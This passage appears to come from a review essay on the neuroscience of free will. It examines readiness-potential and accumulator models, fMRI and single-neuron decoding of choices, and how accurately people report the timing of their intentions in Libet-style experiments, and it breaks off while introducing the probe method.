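The strongest evidence for a consistent process of preparation comes from how much the EEG varies from trial to trial. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had 22 people watch randomly moving dots and wait for them to start drifting left or right. A correct response earned two pence. The wait could last up to a minute, and people could skip it at any time by pressing both keys, which earned one penny. The experiment lasted an hour, so they had a reason to skip some of the long waits. In other blocks they could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red, and the experimenters matched the timing of the red cross to each person's earlier skips.

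The voltage varied less and less across trials as a skip approached, and from about 1.5 seconds before the skip it converged more for self-initiated skips than for cued ones. Some convergence is expected because the accumulator's signal reaches the same threshold on every trial. In the worked example, the signal's spread across trials is about 0.093 two seconds before the crossing, 0.080 one second before, and zero at the crossing. To reproduce the difference between the two conditions, however, Khalighinejad and colleagues had to let the size of the noise change over time. It fell before self-initiated skips and rose slightly before cued ones. The EEG also became steadier within single trials before self-initiated skips.

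A process that reduces noise before a movement looks rather like preparation. Schurger, who took part in the study, and colleagues replied in the 2021 review that a change in the average or the variability before an event need not reflect an intention to bring the event about. They are right that the finding does not prove intention, but if the noise falls, the accumulator model needs an explanation of what reduces it, and the original version has none. Khalighinejad and colleagues allow that the process may be necessary for a self-initiated action without being sufficient, in which case the brain could begin preparing without having decided to move.

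The experiment also illustrates a problem with baselines. EEG voltage has no natural zero, so researchers usually subtract the average voltage in an early window, such as 2.5 to 2 seconds before the movement, from the whole recording. This assumes that the RP has not begun by then. In the worked example, the average signal 2.25 seconds before the crossing is already about a third of the way from its resting level to the threshold. Subtracting it hides that part of the rise, so a curve without a beginning appears to start from zero at about the time of the window. It also removes existing differences between trials, which are the differences that matter in the accumulator account.

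Khalighinejad and colleagues took their baseline at the moment of the movement instead. This forced the variability to zero at that moment, so part of the convergence was an artefact. But they treated both conditions the same way, and got consistent results when they used the whole stretch of recording as the baseline. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene avoided the problem in the click experiment by not applying a baseline correction.

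The RP also depends on the upcoming movement, which is a different kind of evidence that it reflects preparation. In *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, Becerra-Casillas, Diaz-Lozano and colleagues (2026) had 28 people bend an elbow at moments of their own choosing while holding a handle with no added weight, 1 kg or 2 kg. The peak of the RP at the top of the head grew from 5.8 to 7.3 to 8.1 microvolts as the load increased. It shrank when people had to move more slowly, from 8.7 microvolts for a movement lasting two seconds to 5.4 for one lasting six. Becerra-Casillas and colleagues conclude that the RP is a graded measure of preparatory effort, not a fixed marker of volition.

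They analysed each person's data only for conditions in which that person showed a clear RP, so each condition included about 14 of the 28 people on average. This selection could have influenced the effect sizes they found. The effects also appeared mainly in the last half second before the movement, when the RP grew with load and shrank with duration. Between 2 and 0.5 seconds before the movement, duration made no difference and load had only a slight effect. Late-decision accounts are compatible with the end of the RP reflecting the brain carrying out a movement. The classic reading also requires the early part to be specific preparation, but load and duration hardly changed that part.

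### Does noise do the work?

Bogler and colleagues object that the accumulator model's steady push contributes more to the movement than random noise does, although people often summarize the model by saying that noise triggers the movement. After one second the push has added 0.11, about the same as the typical size of the accumulated noise, 0.10. After nine seconds it has added 0.99, while the noise is typically around 0.30 and could be in either direction. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the push had contributed 0.7 on average by the time the signal crossed the threshold, and the noise had contributed nothing on average. The leak had removed the difference between that 0.7 and the threshold.

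Bogler and colleagues compare the steady push and the noise to a strong person leaning on a stuck door, which opens when a weak person rattles it. Both are necessary, but the strong person supplies most of the force. The noise still explains why some waits are longer than others, because the push is the same on every trial. In long trials, the noise has mostly held the signal back.

The push matters even more in a later version of the model. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the moment-to-moment noise with noise that drifts slowly, as recorded brain activity does, and suggested that the RP reflects this input noise rather than the accumulator's output. The best-fitting values were $I = 0.1$, $k = 0.6$ and a threshold of 0.1256. Without noise, the accumulated signal would rise towards $I/k = 0.167$ and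 cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds every time.

Bogler and colleagues show that a model with no noise during the trial fits much of the same evidence. In this model, a linear ballistic accumulator, the signal starts each trial at a random level and rises in a straight line at a random rate. In their simulation, the starting point lies between 0 and 4,000, the average rate is 1 per step and the threshold is 6,000. A trial that starts at 3,000 and climbs at 1 per step takes 3,000 steps, while one that starts at 1,000 and climbs at half that rate takes 10,000. The model reproduces the typical spread of waiting times and, after rescaling, the RP. It also accounts for the click experiment, because a signal that has climbed further needs less time to reach the threshold.

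The two models do not fit all the evidence equally well. Straight lines average to a straight line, so *Probing for intentions* (2025) had to delay the start of the climb by 2.5 seconds to get the RP's curved shape from a linear accumulator. But Schurger and colleagues note that the RP looks curved in some studies and more like a straight ramp in others. A steady climb might also predict faster responses to clicks late in a trial, which the click experiment did not find. That experiment had only thirteen participants, though, and the prediction is not clear-cut, because the trials still running late would mostly be those with a slow climb.

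Animal recordings have not settled the matter either. Masayoshi Murakami and colleagues recorded from rats that could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons in the rats' motor cortex ramped up just before the animals gave up, and an accumulator model could explain this activity. Schurger and colleagues take this as support for the late-decision account. Bogler and colleagues point out that other neurons predicted how long the rat would wait, mostly around the start of the trial or before it. This suggests that something set the waiting time early, as in the linear model, though the early activity could also have reflected the rat's expectation of when the large reward would come.

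If the linear model is right, the first premise of the sceptical argument is still wrong as stated, because the timing of the movement is fixed when the trial begins, seconds before the visible start of the RP. A sceptic could revise the premise to say that the brain decides at the start of the trial. But a rate of climb that will lead to a movement if nothing intervenes is not obviously a decision, and the model does not specify whether the person could still stop.

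It also does not specify that whatever sets the rate is unconscious. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene found that people who had waited a long time on one trial tended to wait a long time on the next. Their model has no memory between trials, so it does not explain this. Bogler and colleagues suggest that volunteers may be keeping track of time, holding back an impulse to press straight away, or worrying about whether they are being spontaneous enough. A volunteer who decides at the start of a trial to wait longer, because she thinks she has been pressing too soon, has consciously settled, well before the RP appears, roughly when she will move.

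## How early can brain activity predict an action?

If the brain settles on a movement well before the person is aware of intending it, it should be possible to predict the movement from that early brain activity. Researchers test this by decoding, which means training a computer program, called a classifier, to sort brain recordings into categories. They give it recordings labeled, for example, "left press" or "right press", and it searches for a rule that separates the two. Then they apply the rule to recordings they kept out of the training and count how often it is right. With two equally common categories, guessing would be right half the time, so the chance level is 50%.

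A classifier's training labels determine what it can predict. One trained on left and right presses can predict which button someone will choose. Predicting whether or when they will move requires training on recordings of people who are about to move and of people who are not. A classifier that predicts the choice well may not predict whether or when the press will happen, since someone might favour the left button for a long time without getting any closer to pressing it.

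### Left or right, seconds ahead

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues tried to predict choices with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This method measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons by a few seconds, but it locates activity much more precisely than EEG. Volunteers watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. They pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they liked, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they became aware of their decision.

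*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that a classifier predicted with 55–60% accuracy which button people would press, up to seven seconds before they reported deciding. The earliest information came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. The motor areas carried information about the choice only after the reported decision. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the result as an unconscious process that has already "decided" while the person still thinks the choice is open.

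Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner, scanning only the front of the brain. In the eleven students they analysed, accuracy in predicting a left or right press rose above chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision and reached 57% just before it. Overall activity was the same before left and right presses. Only the fine pattern across neighbouring points differed, and that difference varied from student to student.

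When people choose between two buttons, the brain activity that predicts their choice might reflect preparation to move one hand. In *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions*, Soon, He and colleagues (2013) therefore asked people to decide whether to add or subtract numbers, and could predict the choice four seconds before people reported making it. A Why Evolution Is True blog post, *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013), puts the accuracy at about 59%. Across the three studies, accuracy stayed between 55% and 60% and the lead time was shortest in the last, which does not support the post's argument that such experiments are getting harder to dismiss as their predictions become more accurate and reach further ahead.

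### What an accuracy of 60% shows

A fair choice between two options carries one bit of uncertainty. A prediction that is right with probability $p$ removes

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of it. At 60% this comes to 0.029 bits, or about 3% of what there is to know. At 57% it is 0.014 bits. Statistical tests can establish that such an accuracy is better than chance, which is a real finding about the brain, but an observer with this classifier would still be wrong about the choice four times in ten.

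The 57% success rate in Bode and colleagues' study is for patterns that each pool five or six choices. Students pressed a button about eleven times in each five-minute run, and the researchers estimated one pattern for all the left presses and one for all the right presses. They trained the classifier on nine runs, then used it to label the two patterns from the tenth. The success rate for individual choices would probably be lower.

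Quite different processes could produce the same accuracy. The brain might lean slightly towards one button before every press but settle the choice only later. Or it might settle the choice early on a few trials and not at all on the rest. For example, a classifier that was always right on 14% of trials and guessed on the others would have an accuracy of 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 57%. The brain might also settle every choice early, with fMRI detecting this very poorly.

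Bode and colleagues found that the patterns of brain activity grew more alike and more informative as the decision approached. They suggest that the pattern drifts towards a typical form and that a conscious decision follows when it crosses a threshold. If so, the classifier's early predictions detect a drift that has not yet reached the threshold, much as in the accumulator model.

### Habits and earlier choices

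People are bad at choosing at random. Someone who has just pressed left may be a little more likely to press right next, and a trace of the last press may remain in the brain as the next one approaches. Suppose a volunteer switches buttons on 60% of trials, and the classifier can identify the previous button from the scan 80% of the time. If it always predicted a switch from the button it identified, it would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of trials without detecting anything about the coming decision.

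A preference for one button could not have this effect in the 2011 study. Each run supplied one left pattern and one right pattern, so a classifier that always answered "left" would have scored exactly 50%. Habits of switching between buttons are harder to rule out. Bode and colleagues tested the order of presses for randomness and found a departure from it in only one of 110 runs, but they acknowledge that a run of about eleven presses is too short for the test to be very informative. The timing is better evidence against such habits. Presses were about 30 seconds apart on average, and the scans held no information about the next choice early in the trial, when any trace of the previous choice should have been strongest.

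Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) address the problem directly in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*. A sharper test is to compare how well the same activity predicts the previous choice and the next one. If the classifier were using a trace of the previous choice, it should predict that choice better, as in the example (80% against 56%). In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) report that it predicts the next choice better. This counts against the explanation, though the argument comes from the group that made the original claim.

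### Recording from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain give much higher accuracies. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from twelve such patients as the patients did Libet's task, pressing a key when they felt the urge and reporting W. On average, W came 193 ms before the press.

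The electrodes picked up 1,019 units. About a third were single neurons, and the rest were small groups of neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of the 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, 128 (17%) fired at a different rate in the 400 ms before W than they had 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it. Some fired faster and others slower. Only 8% of units in the temporal lobe changed. The number of medial frontal units that had changed their firing rate rose from 55 at one second before W to all 128 as W approached.

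Using 256 units from the supplementary motor area, Fried and colleagues' classifier could distinguish activity 700 ms before W from the earlier baseline with an accuracy above 80%. No single patient had that many units, so they pooled units from different patients and treated them as if they had been recorded at the same time. With 37 units from a single session, accuracy was 73% at half a second before W. They also used a classifier to estimate the time of W itself. It detected W in 98% of trials, on average 152 ms too early, with a standard deviation of 370 ms.

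These figures are much higher than 60%, but they measure how well a classifier could tell a late moment from an early moment in the same trial, with chance still at 50%. Every trial ended in a key press, so Fried and colleagues could not count how often the same neurons changed their firing in the same way without a press following. Three further patients could choose which hand to use, and the researchers predicted their choice well above chance. This result is more comparable to the imaging studies, but it comes from only 83 units.

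### Why an antecedent can be a poor predictor

Brain activity that rises before an action is easy to find. In *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, Sakata, Itoh and colleagues (2017) had twenty men squeeze a ball two or three times a minute, either when they felt the urge or in response to a cue. The fMRI signal started rising about five seconds before the free squeezes, so the neurons had probably started even earlier. It rose in the supplementary motor area, as expected, but also in visual and auditory cortex, although nothing on the screen had changed. Sakata and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational.

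*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published by the journal *eLife*, uses dieting as an analogy to explain the difficulty. People who go on a diet have usually been gaining weight. Averaging their weight backwards from the first day of the diet would show a reliable rise, but nobody would conclude that they decided to diet when the rise began. The rise would also be a poor predictor of dieting. If, for illustration, 30% of adults gain weight in a given year, 5% start a diet, and 90% of the dieters had gained weight first, then only 15% of the people who gain weight start a diet (0.9 × 0.05 / 0.3). Finding this out requires looking at people who did not diet as well.

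Most studies that predict *when* someone will move include no trials that end without a movement. They compare brain activity just before a movement with activity a few seconds earlier, as Fried and colleagues did. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports predictions several seconds ahead, but Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that its comparison data also came from trials that ended in a movement.

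### A slideshow with and without button presses

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues included the missing control in their task. They recorded EEG from fifteen people, after excluding two others for noisy data, as they watched a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each photograph, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared. On manual trials, people looked at the photograph for at least about three seconds, without counting, and pressed a button when they wanted the next one. On automatic trials, the slide changed by itself after a delay drawn from that person's viewing times on manual trials. People therefore waited about equally long in both conditions and expected the same change on the screen, but they moved only on manual trials.

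Each person completed between 350 and 1,400 trials. The classifier examined half a second of EEG at a time, from 23 electrodes and every pairing of them, and combined 200 simple rules to classify the trial as manual or automatic. The researchers repeated this every 20 ms along the recording. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen manual trial as more manual-like than a randomly chosen automatic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

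The usual slow negative buildup appeared before the presses. The AUC stayed near chance through most of this buildup, then climbed steeply and reached 0.87 just after the press. Onsets again depend on the detection method, so the preprint gives three for each curve, in seconds relative to the press.

| Method of finding the onset | Buildup in the averaged EEG | Classifier better than chance |
|---|---|---|
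| By eye | −1.13 | −0.44 |
| 90% of the area under the curve | −0.77 | −0.34 |
| First significant difference | −0.53 | −0.10 |

The headline figure of 100 ms is the last of these. The earlier ones are partly due to three unusual participants, and in the typical participant the AUC became reliably better than chance only around the time of the press. By any method, the buildup began several hundred milliseconds before anyone could use it to predict a press.

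The researchers then trained the same classifier in the conventional way, to distinguish brain activity at each moment from activity 3 to 2.5 seconds before the same press. It seemed to succeed one to two seconds earlier than when automatic trials were the control.

The earlier example of shares that have just reached £100 shows the problem. Yesterday's price is easy to tell from last month's, because yesterday's must have been close to £100 and last month's could have been almost anything. But this doesn't help identify which shares on the market will reach £100 tomorrow. Any signal that changes slowly will produce the same illusion. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues confirmed this with two sets of simulated data, one from an accumulator and one of "pink" noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. Neither contained an early decision, but the conventional comparison still "predicted"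 the event well ahead of time. The matched comparison stayed at chance, as it had to, because the researchers had randomly labelled identical trials "manual" or "automatic".

### How much weight can a null result bear?

The warning about early baselines seems sound because it follows from the arithmetic of slow signals. The claim that the brain commits to moving only about 100 ms beforehand is less certain because it depends on not finding earlier differences. One of *eLife*'s reviewers objected that fifteen people is a small sample for concluding that there are none. The average AUC was slightly above the chance level of 0.5 earlier on, and the averaged EEG in the two conditions visibly separated about half a second before the press. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply that their classifier did extremely well around the press and detected slow changes in the conventional comparison. But those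 effects are large, and the classifier could still have missed small ones.

The preprint's results give reason to take this objection seriously. On manual trials people knew from the first second that they would press the button, and on automatic trials they knew they would not, so they had a distal intention throughout the wait only on manual trials. The classifier could detect this difference while the instruction was on the screen and shortly afterwards, but then stopped detecting it. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that the EEG may not have captured the activity carrying this information. The EEG could have missed an early commitment to press in the same way, and they allow that one might exist at the level of individual neurons. Their narrower conclusion, that the slow EEG buildup does not behave like the sign of a commitment, still holds.

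The same reviewer pointed out that each AUC value draws on the preceding 500 ms, so the value at −100 ms uses data from as far back as −600 ms. The late success could therefore depend on earlier activity than it appears to. This objection seems less damaging, because the window ending at −300 ms shares more than half its data with the one ending at −100 ms, and the classifier got little information from it. The activity that made the difference probably occurred between −300 and −100 ms.

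A second reviewer argued that because only one condition included a movement, the results explain the presence of movement and not of an intention to move. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that any extra difference between the conditions should make them easier to tell apart. That defends the null result but doesn't answer the reviewer's point about the late signal, since activity in the last 100 ms could be the brain carrying out a decision it had made a little earlier.

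The slideshow experiment concerns whether and when people move, so it doesn't address the left-or-right studies. *From intention to action* (Jeay-Bizot, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the slideshow work, also examines what people choose. It reports that when people made spontaneous decisions that also felt spontaneous to them, the early brain signals were not specific to what they chose. It concludes that nobody has yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them.

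This is hard to reconcile with the imaging results, which are specific to the outcome, though only weakly. Some of the choices in the scanner may have been less spontaneous than the instructions asked. The letter reports are evidence against much planning. Students who had decided more than about a second early should have found their letter missing from the options, but students reported a missing or forgotten letter on only about 1% of trials. Yet when Bode and colleagues asked how often they had decided early and waited, nine of the eleven gave a rating above "never". The researchers asked this only once, after the scan, so they could not separate the choices that had felt spontaneous from the others and test the classifier on each.

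## How accurately can people report when they intended to act?

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that W marks when the conscious intention to move begins. All the evidence for W comes from people reporting, after they move, where a spot was on a dial. Triggiani and colleagues distinguish four times that could all differ: when the brain state underlying the intention starts, when the person becomes conscious of it, what time they report, and when they make the report. Libet wanted to know when people became conscious of the intention, but he recorded the time they reported.

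### Timing an inner event with a dial

People doing Libet's task have to notice the wish to move, see where the spot is at that moment, and remember its position until the end of the trial. They can make errors at each step.

The wish to act may have no sharp beginning. Thoughts last for tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so one person might report when a wish started and another when it was strongest. Even a key press usually lasts more than 200 ms, and most experiments do not specify which part of the press people should time.

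Reading the dial also distorts the reports. *Decoding time from space* traces the method back to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who found that people report later positions when the pointer moves faster. Another early researcher, Geiger, found that people timed sounds too late when the pointer was descending on the right of the dial and too early when it was climbing on the left. Memory can also shift the reported position, because people tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. On Libet's dial, reporting a position one division too far along makes the reported time 43 ms later.

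The review combines these errors in a simple equation:

$$t_{\text{reported}} = t_{\text{event}} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the time it takes to become aware of the event, which is always positive, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the net effect of all the biases, which can make a report too early or too late.

Experimenters can measure the total error in people's reports of when a sound occurred, because they know the actual time. In a study by Miller and colleagues, volunteers' average errors ranged from 40 ms early to 33 ms late. Each volunteer's reports also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Averaging 40 such reports reduces the random part of the error to about 18 ms (111/√40), but does not reduce a constant bias. Across different laboratories, the average error for a sound has ranged from 166 ms early to 95 ms late. When Miller's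 volunteers reported when they decided to press a key, they placed 10–15% of the decisions after the press.

Astronomers had the same problem long before psychologists did. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because the times he recorded for stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match those of his superior, Nevil Maskelyne. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel later showed that trained observers differ from one another in consistent ways.

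### Does the skin pulse correct the error?

Libet corrected W from −200 to −150 ms because students had timed the skin pulse in the S series about 50 ms too early.

In the equation, the error in timing a pulse includes the delay before the student feels it ($\varepsilon_1$). But W is supposed to be the time of awareness itself, so only the bias ($\varepsilon_2$) should be subtracted from the reported time. Suppose it takes 80 ms to feel a pulse. A total error of −50 ms then implies a bias of −130 ms, and the corrected W would be −200 + 130 = −70 ms. Libet thought that people experience a touch as happening when the stimulus arrives, however long the brain takes to make it conscious. If so, $\varepsilon_1$ is zero and the whole error is bias. His critics disputed this for decades.

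The bias also varies between senses, so it is doubtful that it is the same for a pulse and a wish to act. One comparison found that people gave later times for touches than for sounds or flashes.

The 2018 replication of the whole experiment shows how unstable the correction is. According to Triggiani and colleagues, its average W was 105 ms later than Libet's, or about −95 ms, and its average S was 193 ms later, or about 143 ms after the pulse. Subtracting that error gives a corrected W of about −240 ms, which is further from the movement, whereas the same correction moved Libet's W closer to it. The replicators suspected that the discrepancy arose because their volunteers had not been trained with the pulse.

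### Is there an urge to time?

Libet and colleagues told students to let the urge to act come by itself, which assumes that one will come. But people do many things voluntarily without a separate urge beforehand. *Decoding time from space* repeats the philosopher John Searle's example of someone absorbed in a philosophical problem who gets up and walks across the room. The walking is conscious and voluntary, but no conscious intention has to precede it.

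In 1990, Keller and Heckhausen had eight people count backwards in threes from 3,521 while the experimenters watched for small spontaneous movements, such as a flexed wrist, and noted whether the person had been aware of making them. A readiness potential also preceded the movements people had not been aware of, though it was smaller than the one before conscious movements.

In *Libet's experiment*, Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2017) found that untrained volunteers tend to report the same time for the urge to move and the movement itself. If an urge reliably preceded each movement in Libet's task, people should be able to tell the two apart without practice. The usual gap between the reported times of the urge (W) and the movement (M) appeared in people who had already done the M task, and the researchers concluded that people probably infer W. Sanford (2019), in *Volition and the Readiness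 Potential*, got the same result in a large experiment with mouse clicks. One group first reported when they had clicked and the other when they had intended to click, and neither knew that a second task was coming. The two groups' reports did not differ on this first task. Libet's students, by contrast, had timed both events over many sessions.

This order effect has two possible explanations. Doing the M task might teach people that W is supposed to come earlier, so they start reporting it earlier. Or it might teach them to notice a real difference they had overlooked, as a novice wine taster learns to separate two flavours. The order effect alone cannot show which is right. Either way, the procedure partly accounts for the 100 ms or so that usually separates W from M. It also affects the exact size of the gap, which in Braun and colleagues' meta-analysis was 28 ms longer in studies that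 asked about an "urge" than in those that asked about an "intention".

In 2007, Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole varied when volunteers learned what to report. The volunteers pressed a key, which produced a tone, and in some conditions they learned only afterwards whether to report the time of their intention, the press or the tone. In those conditions, they gave about the same time for all three. People apparently have to be watching for an intention to time it separately from the action and its effect.

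Watching for an intention also alters the brain activity that researchers compare with W. *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions* (Lau, Rogers and Passingham, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which timing an intention increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a region towards the front of the brain that is involved in preparing movements. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, several studies have found that the RP starts earlier when people attend to their decisions. In *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) had 25 people use a virtual-reality version of the clock and found a larger early RP when they were timing their decision to press a key. So the task of reporting W can change both W and the start of the RP, the two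 times that Libet compared.

### Events after the movement

A change in W may reflect a change in the intention itself rather than a reporting error. In one experiment, people reported W at −283 ms when they always pressed a key and at −408 ms when they could also choose to hold back at the last moment. They may have formed intentions earlier when they had a choice to consider. In another experiment, weak electrical stimulation of the motor cortex or part of the parietal lobe moved W 60–70 ms earlier without changing M, possibly because it affected when the intention arose.

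An event after the movement cannot change when the intention occurred. If it changes W, it must be changing the report.

Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse from a coil held to the head to briefly disturb the cortex beneath it. Volunteers pressed a button whenever they chose and then reported the time of either their intention or the press. The pulse reached the pre-SMA either as they moved or 200 ms later. On half the trials the experimenters pointed the coil away from the head for comparison.

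With real stimulation, W was 9 ms earlier when the pulse came at the movement and 16 ms earlier when it came 200 ms after. M shifted by 14 and 9 ms. Triggiani and colleagues, who give these figures, say M also moved earlier, but the original paper reports that it moved later, so the gap between the reported times of intention and movement widened by about 23 to 25 ms. Stimulation had no such effect when it came half a second or more after the movement, when it targeted the primary motor cortex, or when people moved in response to a touch. Lau and colleagues concluded that the experienced time of an intention depends partly on brain activity after the action, and proposed that the brain estimates this time by combining several noisy cues, so that disturbing one shifts the estimate. The shifts are small compared with Libet's 350 ms, but they show that the brain had not yet fixed the time of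 the intention when the hand moved.

Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, misled people about when they had moved. Volunteers pressed a button that gave no click they could feel, and heard a beep 5 to 60 ms later. The reported time of the decision moved later in step with the beep. For every delay longer than 5 ms, the reported decision came after the muscles had started the movement. In a second experiment, people watched their hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 ms made the reported decision time 44 ms later. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted.

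The 44 ms shift leaves room for doubt that W was "largely" inferred. If people had worked out W by subtracting a fixed amount from the time of the movement they saw, a delay of 120 ms should have shifted W by 120 ms, but W shifted by only about a third of that. People could still feel their hand moving, which may explain the difference, but some trace of the decision itself could also have kept their reports from shifting further.

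Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017) used a much longer delay in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions from their consequences*. They analysed reports from 49 students whose key presses produced a tone either immediately or after half a second. On average, the students placed their decision 11 ms before the press when the tone was immediate and 28 ms after the press when it was delayed. The delayed tone shifted their reports most in the early trials. By the last ten of the 40 delayed trials, students no longer placed their decisions after the press, though they did not clearly place them before it either. They seem to have learned how much time to subtract from the tone, which is hard to explain if they were simply reporting a moment they had noticed.

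In Haggard and Cole's study, a tone after the key press did not affect W when people knew in advance that they would have to time their intention. Kong and colleagues, however, found that a tone 250 ms after the press shifted reported decision times towards the tone. Feedback can therefore shift W, but the shift depends on the circumstances and is usually much smaller than the delay that causes it.

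### A hand moved through a brain implant

In most people, researchers cannot separate an intention to move from the movement that follows. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, did so with a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands after a neck injury. He had an implant of 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When he tried to close his right hand, a computer program detected the accompanying brain activity, and a sleeve of electrodes then stimulated his forearm muscles to close the hand round a ball. A tone followed 300 ms later.

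The researchers could leave out any link in this chain. They could switch off the sleeve, so that he intended to close his hand but it didn't move, or stimulate the muscles when he had no intention of moving. He watched a Libet clock throughout and reported the time of his intention, the movement or the tone. He gave 50 reports of each kind per condition over 12 sessions. The table gives his median reports in milliseconds, relative to when the hand moved or would have moved.

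| Condition | Reported intention | Reported movement |
|---|---|---|
| He intended the movement and the hand moved | −597 | −526 |
| He intended the movement and the hand stayed still | −796 | none |
| The hand moved without his intending it | none | −355 |

The participant judged his intention to be about 200 ms earlier when no movement followed, and his movement to be about 170 ms earlier when he had intended it. So intention and movement seemed closer together when both occurred, which fits the idea that a movement shifts the reported time of the intention towards itself. But the conditions were tested in separate blocks, so he may have learned to expect that his hand would stay still. Some of the shift could then have arisen before the movement was due.

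Noel and colleagues also compared the reports with the firing of neurons in his motor cortex. On trials without movement, average firing rose clearly above its baseline 14 ms after the time he reported for his intention. To test the precision of this match, they shifted each report by a random amount and repeated the analysis. The result held until the shifts reached about 120 ms in either direction, so the 14 ms gap is too small to show whether the firing or the intention came first.

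Other measures of activity in the same brain area give earlier times. Noel and colleagues fitted curves to the firing of single neurons on individual trials and found that the firing changed on average 108 ms before the reported intention. The program's output began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1,100 ms before the hand moved, about half a second before the reported intention.

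The man also placed his movements about 455 ms too early and the tones about 512 ms too early. Noel and colleagues suggest that his injury, or years of using the implant, may have altered his sense of timing, but they matched the neurons to his uncorrected reports. If his intention reports were also about 455 ms early, the firing began about 440 ms before the intention, a larger gap than Libet's. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to intentions, so the match between firing and intention is valid only if he reported his intentions accurately, which the data cannot test.

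We can learn a lot about this man from fifty reports per condition, but little about people in general. He had used such a system for more than five years, and activity in his motor cortex made his hand close, so he may have learned to treat that activity as his intention. Noel and colleagues call for tests in people without injuries, using devices that need no surgery.

### A wrong time is not a missing intention

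None of these experiments shows that people had no intention before they moved, because people can mistime an event that did happen. Libet's students mistimed a real pulse on the hand, and Kinnebrook and Maskelyne disagreed about when a star crossed the line, although both saw it cross.

The comparison is limited because a star or a pulse leaves evidence independent of anyone's report, and an intention usually does not. If Banks and Isham are right that people mostly work out when they decided from when they moved, people might report an intention just before the movement whether or not they had one, and W would be poor evidence that they did. That would not be evidence against an earlier intention, though, so a sceptic who thinks that there was no intention, or that it came after the movement, needs some other reason.

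These results weaken the second premise, and with it the figure of 350 ms, but they don't show whether the true gap is larger or smaller. If the movement draws W towards it, the intention began earlier than people report and the gap is smaller than Libet thought. Subtracting the students' early bias makes the gap larger. For the intention to have come before the RP in Libet's main series, W would have to be about 350 ms too late. Researchers have used events after the movement to shift W in healthy volunteers, mostly by less than 50 ms, but each shift measures the effect of one influence, not the total error.

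*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives a different reason to think that W is late. It argues that awareness of an intention builds up gradually and that people use the clock to report only the final stage, when they have made up their minds. Some of the brain activity before W would then accompany conscious thinking that had not yet led to a decision. On this view, people may time the final stage quite well, and the mistake is to treat it as the start of awareness.

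Jeay-Bizot's 2026 thesis proposes timing intentions by measuring how suggestible people are when they report whether they were intending to move. A plausible rationale is that people can easily be led to report an intention they have not yet formed, but become harder to sway once they have formed it. The point at which their reports become resistant to suggestion would then indicate when the intention formed. The thesis reports that this method puts the onset of intention closer to that of the neural signals, which would shrink Libet's gap. This closer match does not by itself confirm the new timing, since the early signals may not be decisions.

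## What do people report when they are interrupted before acting?

When people report an intention after moving, the movement and its effects can change what they report. The probe method avoids this by interrupting people at unpredictable moments, usually with a tone or a change on a screen, and asking whether they were about to move. If they answer before moving, they can't infer the intention from the movement. They also don't have to read a clock dial.

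The drawback of interrupting people is that the interrupted movement never takes place. If a colleague asks Ruth whether she was about to get up, and she stays in her chair to answer, nobody can measure how much later she would have got up. Researchers have to estimate the interval from occasions when nobody interrupted.

Interruptions can also change the behaviour under study. In *Probing for intentions*, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019) found that probes made people act about 300 ms sooner on average than in a control condition. Introspecting also changed the brain activity before the movement, and the changes seemed larger when people had to introspect continuously, as the clock method requires.

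### Working backwards from missing tones

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced the method in 2008. Volunteers moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random moments. If they were already preparing to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored the tone.

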